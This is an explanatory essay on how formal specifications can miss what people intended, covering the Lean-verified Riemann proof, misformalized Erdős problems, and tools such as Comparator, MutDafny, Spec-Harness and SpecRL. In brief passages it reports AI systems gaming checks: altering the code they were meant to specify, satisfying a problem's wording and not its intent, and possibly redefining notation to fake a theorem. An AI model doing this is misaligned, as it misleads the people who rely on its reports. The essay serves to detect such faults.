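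Reviewers therefore left the steps to proof checkers. They first checked whether Alpöge had proved the right theorem, as Superinteressante reports. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained an accepted statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), and his main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct, in a declaration that Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes.

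Before the checks, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* warned that Lean can't confirm that the claim being proved is the famous problem. The newsletter Understanding AI left out this risk when it wrote that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs.

### What the statement rests on

The Riemann Hypothesis is about a function called ζ (zeta), which takes a complex number and returns another. A complex number has two parts, a real part and an imaginary part. In words, the hypothesis is:

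> For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Almost everything here depends on the definition of ζ. When the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. For other values of s this sum doesn't converge, but the function has exactly one complex-differentiable extension to every point except s = 1.

Mathlib's statement and definition come from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe. They didn't define ζ by the sum. They started with an integral called Λ₀, subtracted two fractions from it, and multiplied the result by a factor involving π and the gamma function:

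> Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s)
>
> ζ(s) = π^(s/2) / Γ(s/2) × Λ(s), with a correction at s = 0.

A reader can't easily tell from this definition that the function is the right one. But Mathlib also contains proofs that it equals the sum wherever the sum converges and that it is complex-differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. Only one function has both properties, so the proofs settle its value everywhere except at that point. Other theorems in the library confirm familiar facts, such as ζ(2) = π²/6.

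The exception caused trouble. Mathematicians leave ζ(1) undefined, but functions that are undefined at some points are inconvenient in Lean, so its users give them arbitrary values there. For example, 1/0 is 0. The term 1/(1 − s) is therefore 0 at s = 1, and ζ(1) gets a value that nobody chose.

When Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, it had only the two conditions shown above. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that nobody knew what value Mathlib assigned to ζ(1). If it were 0, then s = 1 would be a zero whose real part is 1, and the formal statement would be false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. An AI system could then have "disproved the Riemann Hypothesis" in a few lines, and the proof checker would have correctly accepted the disproof.

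Loeffler and Stoll calculated that Mathlib's ζ(1) is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ ≈ 0.577. Since that isn't 0, the statement had been correct, but only by luck. They warn that AI systems searching for proofs could exploit such oversights, and that mathematicians might then believe a conjecture had been settled when the system had only settled a much easier statement that looked similar.

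The choice of statement also matters because a conjecture can have several formal versions. In 2020 Brandon Gomes and Alex Kontorovich formalized a version of the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean that uses a different function from Mathlib's version, and Loeffler and Stoll hadn't tried to prove the two equivalent. If Alpöge had proved the 2020 version, someone would have had to prove that equivalence before anyone could claim a proof of Mathlib's version.

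According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland checked whether the proof could also be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This check on the statement resembles the exercise in which students define "ordered" twice and prove that the definitions agree. Some of the equivalent statements are about counting primes and don't mention ζ, so if ζ were defined incorrectly, the attempt to derive them would probably fail.

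### The proof's standing

Alpöge's proof soon got much shorter. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two versions that prove the same results. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be easier to follow, and the other has about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the 76,000-line version the next day and found no errors.

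He has also been writing a guide that explains the argument to mathematicians. Its second version was 265 pages long, and according to Superinteressante, a central step still depended on 13 assumptions that the guide didn't prove.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, described the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as formally verified and called the announcement historic in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December. But it expects that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. Its president had told the BBC that the institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

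A specification gap remains even in this favourable case. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true, and Lean can check a proof either way. They also wanted to know why, and nobody has formally defined what it means for a proof to explain a result.

### Comparing the theorem proved with the theorem set

A Lean file can appear to prove a famous theorem when it doesn't. Suppose its last line proves a statement named "RiemannHypothesis", but an earlier line defines that name to mean 1 + 1 = 2. The proof checker accepts the file, and a reader who looks only at the last line will wrongly believe that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved. In a file of 17 million lines, nobody would find the earlier definition by reading.

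A proof can also pass the checker in subtler ways without establishing the intended statement. Rute (2025), discussing when to believe an AI's proof of an open problem, mentions contradictory assumptions placed before the theorem. If a file assumes both that n is positive and that n is 0, any claim about n follows. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on a large collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, warns that a model might redefine part of the surrounding notation, so that the theorem looks unchanged but means something else.

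Comparator is a tool for catching such substitutions. The person who sets the problem writes a file containing the theorem's statement with a gap where the proof should go. The solver submits a separate file with a proof. Comparator then checks that:

- the theorem in the solver's file has the same statement, including every definition that the statement depends on;
- the proof uses no axioms beyond those the problem setter allows;
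- Lean's proof checker accepts the proof.

In the invented example, Comparator would reject the file because its definition of "RiemannHypothesis" is different. The reviewer no longer has to read the solver's file to know what it proves, but she still relies on the proof checker, whose reliability is a separate matter.

Comparator can't check whether the problem setter wrote the right statement. If Mathlib's ζ(1) had been 0, Comparator would still have confirmed that a disproof settled exactly the statement in the library. Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* therefore uses Comparator to check submitted solutions automatically, but has people review new problems before adding them.

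It therefore helps to fix the statement before anyone has a proof, and then to use it unchanged. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴* (2026) copies an existing definition exactly, because otherwise "a translation layer must itself be trusted". The conjecture is that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. A number is powerful if, for every prime that divides it, the prime's square divides it too. The copied definition counts 0 and 1 as powerful, which is harmless because 2 isn't powerful, so 0, 1 and 2 aren't a counterexample.

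OpenAI did something similar for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI used the collection's existing statement and changed only technical details such as notation. The official prize problem offers four alternatives, and OpenAI proved the two in which the equations break down while an outside force acts on the fluid. This answers the prize question as written, but it doesn't establish whether the equations can break down without such a force.

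### Misformalized open problems

Google DeepMind maintains the *Formal Conjectures* collection, which contains 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open problems. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations in it. In 83% of them, the formalizer misrepresented a clear informal statement or wrote Lean that didn't mean what it was supposed to. In the rest, the error could also lie in the original problem, which might omit a condition or fail to say what its author intended.

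Many of the problems come from Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed hundreds of them, often in passing. AI systems have attempted many of these, and DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus has solved nine. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes the system as keeping a population of unfinished Lean proofs. Language models revise the proofs using Lean's error messages, other models rank the results, and a specialized prover attempts individual steps. The system can either prove or disprove a conjecture. *h1* (2026) reports that it can edit only marked regions of a file, which prevents it from changing the problem statement but doesn't fix a statement that was already wrong.

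Erdős Problem 728 shows how easily that can happen. For a whole number n, let n! be the product of all numbers from 1 to n. The posted problem was roughly as follows. Given a small ε and a constant C, are there infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both at least εn, such that

> a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, and a + b > n + C log n?

A trivial proof shows that the answer is yes. If a = b = n, then a + b − n is also n, so both products are n! × n!, and every number divides itself. The remaining condition becomes 2n > n + C log n, which is true for every large enough n.

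Nobody would have bothered to ask a question with such a trivial solution. If a and b must also be at most (1 − ε)n, that solution disappears and the problem becomes hard. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system that writes Lean proofs, solved a version of this kind in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognized Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature, but acknowledges that the posted wording was vague and Erdős's intention unclear. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) more cautiously describes the result as an answer to a strengthened version that people interpret as the intended question. Lean can certify a proof of either version, but people had to choose between them.

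Google DeepMind encountered the same difficulty with answers in ordinary language. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), DeepMind reported that Aletheia, an agent based on its Gemini model, had solved four Erdős problems autonomously. But in DeepMind's wider study of Gemini on these problems, some solutions satisfied a problem's wording without answering the intended question.

A missing condition can also make a problem trivially false. Problem 978 originally asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that aren't divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Suppose k = 5 and every value of f is a multiple of 8. Since 8 is 2³, no value qualifies, and the answer is no. After several attempts to formalize the problem, mathematicians added a condition that excludes these polynomials and some others. Writing the problem in Lean improved the original, because they had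 to state something that an expert reader would have taken for granted.

Problems whose answer is a number create another loophole. An example is finding the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. If the formal problem has a blank for the answer, a solver could fill it with "the smallest number of colours that works" and prove in one step that this is correct. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 formal conjectures, closes the loophole by replacing the question with three conjectures, one for each possible number.

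### Easy proofs as a warning

If a program quickly proves something that experts have failed to prove for fifty years, there is a good chance that the formal statement is wrong. DeepMind looks for such errors by regularly running its provers on statements throughout the collection, trying to prove and disprove them. *Formal Conjectures* reports that people who inspect the results mainly find misformalizations. DeepMind's AlphaProof system also attempts new submissions before reviewers accept them. A strong prover can therefore help check statements without information about what their authors intended.

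How suspicious we should be depends on the prover. Here is an invented example with 1,000 formal statements of open problems, 50 of them misformalized:

| | Weaker prover | Stronger prover |
|---|---|---|
| Misformalized statements it settles | 25 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Faithful statements it settles | 10 of 950 | 285 of 950 |
| Share of its successes that reveal a bad statement | 25 of 35 = 71% | 45 of 330 = 14% |

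The stronger prover exposes more bad statements, but its success on a particular statement is much weaker evidence that the statement is bad. Reviewers also have 330 results to inspect instead of 35. They will have to check how each proof works, such as whether it depends on a special case like n = 0 or never uses one of the assumptions. Unused assumptions aren't always a bad sign. The formal statement of Erdős Problem 124 contained an extra assumption by mistake, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so the result also held for the intended problem.

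By this standard, the length of the Riemann proof is mildly reassuring. A proof that relied on a mistake like the one at s = 1 would probably fit on a page, but even Anthropic's most compact version has 76,000 lines.

This method misses many errors, however. *Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 statements from the collection, mostly solved problems and simpler supporting results. It found 14 that didn't match their sources:

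- Seven had slightly different meanings but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals.
- Four were impossible to prove as written.
- Three were weaker than intended, and at most two of these had a trivial proof.

An easy proof could expose only those last two. A disproof might expose some of the four impossible ones, but AlphaProof didn't disprove any of the 100 statements in its test runs. Trying to prove the seven altered problems wouldn't reveal that they had been altered, so somebody has to compare the Lean version with the source to find them. The audit's count is a lower bound, and these statements had already passed human review.

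The warning also depends partly on an expectation of difficulty, which mathematicians usually have and software engineers often don't. Problem 728 was supposed to be hard, so a one-line solution looked wrong. To an engineer without that expectation, the one-step proof for the empty-list sorting routine would not have looked wrong.

Mathematicians also have an informal statement to return to. Once somebody had found the trivial answer to Problem 978, experts could agree on what the question should have excluded. This was harder for Problem 728, because nobody was sure what Erdős had meant. If a proposed rule for keeping an AI agent within the scope its user authorized were easy to prove, that might show that the rule is too weak, but people would have no agreed statement to use in correcting it. A prover also has nothing to test until somebody proposes a rule.

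## Experiments in which automated critics look for omitted cases

Once somebody has written a specification, a program can look for faults in it. Most of these critics use one of four methods. Here is how each would treat the one-clause sorting specification, which requires only that the result be ordered:

| Method | What the critic does | Result for the sorting specification |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation testing | Makes a small faulty change to the program and runs the verifier again | A program changed to return the empty list still passes |
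| Testing with wrong outputs | Takes an input with a known answer and tries other outputs | For [3,1], the specification accepts [] as well as [1,3] |
| Checking for triviality | Asks whether any input meets the precondition and whether any output fails the postcondition | Finds nothing, because [3,1] is an output that fails |
| Translating back | Puts the formal text into plain language and compares it with the request | "The result is in order" doesn't say that it contains the original numbers |

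The triviality check misses this fault because the specification rules out some outputs. The check does catch cruder mistakes, which are common.

### Changing the program

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applied mutation testing to 794 Dafny programs that had already passed verification. The tool changes a program in one place, for example by replacing < with ≤ or deleting a statement, and runs the verifier again with the same specification. If verification fails, the specification detects the change, but if it succeeds, someone has to find out why.

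One of their examples has the same fault as GPT-4's specification for the elements two lists have in common, which accepts an empty list as the result. If we delete the step that adds elements to the result, the routine always returns an empty list and still verifies. The repair needs an "if and only if" in the postcondition. It also needs a stronger loop invariant, requiring the result to contain every shared element the loop has passed, because otherwise the verifier couldn't prove the new postcondition.

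The tool can make 40 kinds of change. Amaral and colleagues took 30 from tools for other programming languages and based the other ten on real mistakes by Dafny programmers, which they found by reading 1,475 apparent bug fixes. One of these ten swaps two arguments in a call.

The tool made 118,458 mutants. The verifier rejected 65% of them and accepted 26%, and the rest were invalid programs or timed out. If we leave out the invalid and timed-out mutants, the verifier rejected an average of 82% of each program's mutants. The rate was 72% when mutants from all the programs were pooled, so specifications tended to catch a smaller share of mutants in programs that had more of them.

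Amaral and colleagues then picked 24 files at random and examined the 284 surviving mutants in methods that had a postcondition:

| What the surviving mutant showed | Mutants |
|---|---|
| A weak specification | 77 |
| Nothing, because the mutant behaves exactly like the original | 157 |
| No clear conclusion | 50 |

An equivalent mutant is easy to produce by accident. Suppose a routine returns the larger of two numbers by the rule "if a > b, return a, otherwise return b". Changing > to ≥ makes no difference, because the routine then returns a instead of b only when the two are equal. No specification could reject this mutant without also rejecting the original.

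The 77 useful mutants pointed to only five weak specifications. One was for a method that inserts a value into a search tree. The specification required the output to be a valid search tree but did not require it to contain the new value, so a method that returned the old tree unchanged would have satisfied it. The other four were for programs that language models had written, and other researchers had already noticed the faults in three of those specifications.

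One person took eight hours to go through the 284 mutants. At that speed, the 11,035 survivors in methods with postconditions would take about 310 hours. Amaral and colleagues therefore suggest running the tool during development, when a programmer has only a few new mutants to look at and still remembers what the code should do.

A critic can also change the specification instead of the program. If the program still verifies with a stronger specification, it does something that the original specification didn't require. For the search tree, the critic might add "and the output contains the new value". Somebody must then decide whether the extra requirement matters or just describes how this program happens to work. *IronSpec* combined this method with other checks and found ten specification bugs in six verified systems.

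### Changing the output

Ilya Sergey's group at the National University of Singapore tests specifications before anyone has written a program. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, have a language model write a Lean specification together with about ten test cases, each consisting of an input and its correct output. For every test case, they check three things:

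1. The input meets the precondition.
2. The correct output meets the postcondition.
3. No other output meets the postcondition for the same input.

They use property-based testing, in which a program tries many random values in search of one that breaks a stated rule.

In their example, a routine should return true if a list was sorted and then rotated, as [3,4,1,2] was, and false otherwise. The draft specification says:

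> If the result is true, then the list is sorted and rotated.

For the test input [1,2,3], the correct output is true, since a rotation by zero places counts. This output meets the postcondition, so the second check passes. But false also meets the postcondition, which places no requirement on the input when the result is false. The third check finds this counterexample at once. A routine that always returned false would satisfy the draft, and the repair is again to replace "if" with "if and only if".

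The same draft had a precondition requiring more than one element, which wrongly excludes the list [5]. The test on [1,2,3] can't reveal this error, so a person or a model has to include a test with a one-element list.

Feng and colleagues first tried to prove that each specification gave the right verdict on each test, as Lahiri does for Dafny specifications. In Lean, even simple proofs of this kind took a lot of work, and random testing found the same sort of fault with much less. Researchers judge the work of language models against the reference specifications in two leading benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER, and random testing found faults in roughly 10% of them.

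The third check assumes that each input has only one right answer. If a routine should return any two numbers whose product is 12, both (3,4) and (2,6) are fine, and the check would report a fault in a good specification. It can also miss faults: a specification that accepts one wrong number among billions will probably pass, because random testing is unlikely to try that number. When the tool finds no counterexample, it accepts the test without proving anything about the specification.

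### Two repairs in opposite directions

Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, begin with a short Java method called changeCase. It swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote the following specification for it, where c is the input:

> Precondition: 'A' ≤ c ≤ 'z'.
>
> Postcondition: if 'a' ≤ c ≤ 'z', then 'A' ≤ result ≤ 'Z'.

Java orders characters by their numeric codes. The capitals are 65 to 90, the lowercase letters are 97 to 122, and six other characters, such as the underscore, lie between them. The precondition therefore allows 58 characters. The postcondition accepts any capital as the result for the 26 lowercase letters and any result for the other 32 characters, so a method that always returned 'Q' would satisfy the specification.

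The precondition also excludes '+', '~', digits and spaces, even though the method handles them correctly. The verifier, OpenJML, still accepts the specification because the method satisfies it.

The precondition should allow more. Since the method works for every character, we can delete it. The postcondition should allow less, and the method's code shows what it has to say:

> If 'a' ≤ c ≤ 'z', then result = c − 'a' + 'A'.
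>
> If 'A' ≤ c ≤ 'Z', then result = c − 'A' + 'a'.
>
> Otherwise, result = c.

For 'b', the first line gives 98 − 97 + 65 = 66, which is 'B'.

A mutation score doesn't show that the specification needs these two repairs. Misu and colleagues calculated one with an existing method that makes 33 mutants of changeCase. The original specification rejected 12 of them, an empty specification rejected 3, and an exact postcondition rejected 31, the maximum, because the other two mutants behave the same as changeCase. So the score ranks the three specifications correctly. But deleting the bad precondition, which fixes one of the two faults, raised the count only from 12 to 13, and the extra rejection came from a range check that the verifier couldn't prove.

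Spec-Harness scores the precondition and the postcondition separately. Here is an invented set of tests that shows how this works. The input 'b' should give 'B', 'Q' should give 'q', and '_' and '+' should stay as they are. For each input we also try two wrong outputs, '!' and the character that comes after the right one:

| Specification | Valid inputs it accepts | Wrong outputs it rejects |
|---|---|---|
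| Original | 3 of 4 | 1 of 8 |
| Precondition deleted | 4 of 4 | 1 of 8 |
| Postcondition made exact | 3 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Both repairs | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |

The first column shows that the precondition is too strict, and the second shows that the specification lets wrong outputs through. Spec-Harness also counts the right outputs that the postcondition accepts, which is all of them here, and the bad inputs that the precondition excludes. This last score doesn't apply to changeCase because no input makes the method fail.

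A verifier sometimes fails to prove a true statement, so a failed proof isn't good evidence of a fault. Misu and colleagues therefore have OpenJML try to prove both that the specification accepts a given test and that it rejects the test. If neither proof succeeds within five minutes, the test doesn't count.

They applied the scores to almost 15,000 specifications that OpenJML had accepted, written by language models and by two older tools. Only 36% accepted at least three quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. Two doctoral students rated 100 specifications without seeing the scores. In 67 cases, the combined score for outputs matched their judgment of whether the specification was adequate. Most disagreements involved preconditions that were too strict, so users should read the separate scores rather than rely on one number.

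The scores are also useful as feedback. When Misu and colleagues let OpenAI's Codex agent consult the scores while writing specifications, the share of tasks with an adequate specification rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on another, measured on tests the agent hadn't seen. The gains for two other agents were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. Stronger specifications were harder to prove. On the second benchmark, Claude Code's specifications passed the verifier in 68% of tasks without the feedback and 45% with it.

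### Specifications that hold trivially

A specification can hold trivially if no input meets its precondition, which leaves the verifier nothing to check, or if every output meets its postcondition, which lets any program pass (a post by Sergey's group, Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*).

Misu and colleagues found both faults on a large scale. Of the specifications that OpenJML accepted, 23% had no postcondition. More than half of these contained no specification at all, because the language model had just returned the Java method. In another 6%, the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe.

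The problem was worst in Houdini, an older tool that doesn't use a language model. Houdini had the best pass rate in the study, with 113 of 120 methods verified on one benchmark. It starts with a long list of candidate statements and deletes those that the verifier disproves. But a verifier takes preconditions as given, so it never disproves one. Houdini might therefore keep both "x > 0" and "x < 0" as preconditions. No input meets both, so every claim about the output is provable. In 91% of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input.

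Trivial specifications are easy to check for. One input that the method should handle will expose a precondition that nothing can meet, and one wrong output will expose a postcondition that accepts everything. Nearly trivial specifications are harder to catch this way. Another older tool, Daikon, infers specifications from program runs. For a method that returns the absolute value of a number, Daikon typically inferred that if the input is one of three values recorded in those runs, the output is one of three recorded outputs. This rules out a few wrong answers but doesn't constrain the output for any other input.

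### Comparing two specifications of the same request

Language models have also found faults in specifications while attempting proofs. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the CLEVER benchmark to three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. CLEVER has 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. Each agent wrote its own specification from the English and tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. Separately, it wrote a program and tried to prove that it met the reference. An agent could report that a task was impossible, and the researchers asked it to support this with an argument or a counterexample.

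The audit found 80 reference specifications that were arguably wrong. The researchers who built CLEVER reviewed every finding and accepted all of them. The review wasn't blind, since they had the audit's arguments, but people don't usually concede faults in half of their own benchmark without good reason.

In 48 of the 80, the author had made a mistake in writing the Lean. The most common mistake of this kind, in 15 problems, was an "and" where the author needed "if … then". Here is an invented example, for a routine that should return the square root of n, rounded down:

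> Intended: if n ≥ 0, then result² ≤ n < (result + 1)².
>
> Written: n ≥ 0 and result² ≤ n < (result + 1)².

For n = −1, the second version is false whatever the routine returns, so no program can satisfy it. In 12 other problems, Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently from how the author intended. Twenty-one references were based on a misreading of the English.

Attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. In most of the other cases, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. This happened more often when the fault had weakened the specification.

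Comparing the agent's specification with the reference exposed more faults because a proof of equivalence has to show that each one implies the other. The proof fails if either allows something the other forbids. The agent can then look for an input on which the two disagree, and a person can compare that case with the English description. However, under CLEVER's definition, two specifications are also equivalent if no program can satisfy either of them, and Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

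The random tests by Feng and colleagues had flagged only 18 of the same 161 problems. These tests require far fewer resources and check for a narrower set of faults.

In 13 further problems, the agents' specifications differed from the reference, but both were reasonable readings of the English. Such differences most often concerned inputs at the edge of what the problem allowed. No critic can settle them, for the same reason that no algorithm could tell whether Ann or Ben had asked for duplicates to be removed. Two other problems were infeasible because they depended on unproved mathematical conjectures.

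Sosso and colleagues based their list of faults on Claude's reports, so the reports from the other two agents, GPT-5.4 and Kimi, give some idea of how repeatable the list is. The list has 81 entries, counting one problem with a faulty supporting definition, and the two agents between them flagged the reference as faulty in 77. They also flagged it in 8 of the 80 problems the audit judged sound, and 5 of those 8 have two reasonable readings.

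### Translating the specification back

The tool claimcheck looks for differences between a request and a Dafny lemma, a statement that Dafny has proved. In *New open tool*, a newsletter from the team behind claimcheck, fernanda says her colleague Nada built the tool for a Claude Code hackathon to narrow the gap between the guarantees people claim and the ones they intended.

According to Socket's page on the software package, claimcheck tests claims that a particular lemma covers a particular requirement. One language model translates the lemma into English without seeing the requirement. A different model then compares the translation with the requirement and reports any discrepancy.

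It is important to hide the requirement from the model that translates the lemma. Suppose the request is "return the elements that two lists have in common", and the lemma requires everything in the result to be in both lists. A model that has read the request may well translate the lemma as "the result contains the common elements", because the request suggests that reading. A model that sees only the lemma is more likely to write "everything in the result is in both lists". Comparing this translation with the request may then show that the lemma doesn't require the result to contain the common elements.

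The method needs no program, tests or reference specification, so people can use it where the other methods don't apply. But it compares the lemma only with the written request. If somebody asks for a program to "create a file at /some/path" and the lemma specifies exactly that, the two match, even though neither specifies who may read the file.

The newsletter gives no measured error rate for claimcheck. A fair test would mix sound lemmas with ones known to be faulty, such as CLEVER's 80 bad specifications, and count the faults the tool misses and the sound lemmas it disputes.

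### Counterexamples and opinions

A critic of changeCase might report that the specification accepts 'C' as the result for 'b'. Anyone who can read the formula can check this by substituting the two characters, and a user who can't read it can still say that 'C' is the wrong answer. Neither has to trust the critic, which may be a language model that is often wrong, because they can check and discard a false report in a minute.

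An opinion is harder to use. Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck* describes a related tool that marks each claim as confirmed, disputed or lacking a supporting formal statement. A disputed claim comes with a description of the discrepancy, so a reader knows where to look. But the only way to check a confirmed claim is to read the formal text, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

Surviving mutants are in between. Each is a program that anyone can run through the verifier, but it becomes a counterexample only when somebody finds an input on which it gives a wrong answer. No such input exists for the 157 equivalent mutants in the MutDafny sample. Running each mutant and the original on the same random inputs would probably have identified many of the useful ones without eight hours of reading, although it couldn't show that the rest were equivalent.

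Opinions can also lead to counterexamples. If a model's criticism is that the result may omit common elements, someone can try the lists [1,2] and [2,3] with an empty result. The weak specification will accept it, which confirms the criticism. Feng and colleagues combine the methods by having a language model review each draft before the random tests begin. Sosso and colleagues recommend a similar combination for future benchmarks.

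### What the critics take as correct

Most of these critics need a source of correct behaviour to compare against. Spec-Harness gets its correct outputs by running a reference program, so whatever that program does counts as correct. For example, the changeCase method leaves 'é' unchanged because 'é' comes after 'z' in Java's character numbering. The repaired specification therefore requires 'é' to stay as it is and would get a perfect score, although someone writing in French would expect 'É'. The original program omits this case, so a critic that takes its correct outputs from that program can't find the omission.

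Tests have a similar weakness, since they cover only the cases somebody thought of. Misu and colleagues acknowledge that if no test reaches a branch of a program, their scores can't expose a wrong clause about that branch. Language models could help by proposing more cases, but they are not yet very good at this. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents detailed English specifications of 165 applications, asked for complete test suites, and ran the tests on mutants that each violated one requirement in the specification. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the mutants, and one using GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%.

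The agents had mostly understood the text. About 95% of the tests from these two agents were valid, and the programs they wrote from the same specifications passed more than 90% of the reference tests. Giving agents the working application as well didn't help. They had trouble choosing what to test. For example, one specification said that a command must accept several files, and the mutant ignored every file after the first. One agent's test used two files and caught this, while another's used only one and missed it. The agents were writing ordinary test suites, not formal specifications, and the requirement was already in the text, but a critic that tests a specification has to choose cases in the same way.

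A critic can also vary only what it was built to vary. One that alters outputs will never report that a sorting routine is too slow or copies its list a thousand times. Spec-Harness doesn't check what a method must leave unchanged or what should happen when the method fails. People can extend a critic to cover such properties once they know the properties matter, as they could have for timing leaks after Kocher's discovery.

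Nobody has a reference program for an AI agent that should stay within the scope its user authorized. The user can still judge examples, so a critic could search for actions that the rules about files, addresses and deletions allow but the user would reject, such as rewriting the tests. An engineer could then add a rule against each one, but these rules would forbid only those actions, without defining what it means to stay in scope.

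## Experiments in which models must find the property

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, a language model is given code, a description or both, but no specification to criticize, and has to find the property itself. In some, the model writes a specification. In others, it looks for bugs that it can recognize only by working out what rule the code should follow.

### Writing postconditions for existing code

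In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) asked five language models to write postconditions for 420 methods (named pieces of a larger program) from 121 open-source Python and Java projects. The models received the code, an English description or both.

Zhang and Zhai call a set of postconditions correct if the original method satisfies it on all of the project's tests. They call it complete if it is correct and also rejects every mutant of the method, about 24 on average. They kept only mutants that fail the project's tests. This excludes equivalent mutants, which made up more than half of the sample in the MutDafny study. The two verdicts approximate soundness and completeness, assuming the original method does what people want.

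Here are the results for the two best models, averaged over both languages and all three kinds of input:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on one attempt | 48% | 63% |
| Complete on one attempt | 26% | 21% |
| Correct at least once in five attempts | 80% | 82% |
| Complete at least once in five attempts | 45% | 29% |

Claude wrote more correct postconditions than GPT-5 but fewer complete ones. Only a third of Claude's correct postconditions were also complete, compared with about half of GPT-5's. A model can often be correct by claiming very little. For example, "the result is a list" is true of any method that returns a list, but it rules out almost nothing.

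Zhang and Zhai inspected 50 mutants that correct but incomplete answers had accepted, to see what those answers had failed to check. In 78% of the cases, the postcondition didn't constrain the return value enough. It might check only the value's type, a rough range or a few special cases. About a third of the 50 cases involved a simple value, such as a number, so complicated outputs weren't the main problem. In another 16% of the cases, the postcondition didn't check part of an object's stored data. One postcondition checked every field that a method sets except _points, so it accepted a mutant that set _points wrongly.

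When Claude saw only the code, 39% of its answers for methods under 20 lines were complete, compared with 8% for methods of 40 lines or more.

In a sample of 50 incorrect answers, 54% misused the specification language, for example by referring to the earlier value of a variable that didn't exist then. A short guide to the language raised Claude's rate of correct answers from 63% to 81%, but its rate of complete answers rose only from 21% to 28%. Even with the guide, Claude left out much of what the methods do.

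The completeness scores may understate how good the answers are in practice, because a postcondition that rejects 23 of 24 mutants counts as incomplete. A score can also be too high, since a statement that holds on all the tests may be false on some other input. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Rewarding stronger specifications

Passing a verifier is a poor training reward for models that write specifications, because the postcondition "true" holds whatever a program does and so always passes. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a reward for specifications that rule out wrong outputs.

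Their example is a Dafny method called Max, which returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. A model might write this specification for it:

> If the array isn't empty, the result is at least as large as every element.

This is true but weak, because it accepts 100 as well as 5 for [3,1,4,1,5]. GPT-4's specification for the largest difference in a list had the same fault. In Dafny, the fault also affects code that calls the method, because the verifier checks that code against the method's specification, not its body. If another method calls Max and then searches the array for the position of the result, nobody can prove that the search succeeds, because the specification doesn't require the result to be in the array.

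A stronger candidate adds that clause:

> If the array isn't empty, the result is one of its elements and is at least as large as every element.

To compare such candidates, Huang and colleagues run the method on inputs that a language model suggests, record the outputs, and have the model propose wrong outputs for the same inputs. They give four of these for Max:

| Input | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
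|---|---|---|---|
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [] | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The weak specification scores 1/4 and the stronger one 3/4. Neither requires −1 for an empty array, so both accept the last wrong output.

The training procedure samples several answers for the same program and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If the score depended only on the verifier's result, these two specifications would score the same, and training would not favor either over the other. With the extra score, training favors the stronger one.

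On a benchmark unlike the training data, output from a small model trained this way passed verification about 50% more often than output from one trained only to imitate examples, and its completeness was about 26% higher. Both gains are relative, so a rise from 20% to 30% would count as a 50% gain.

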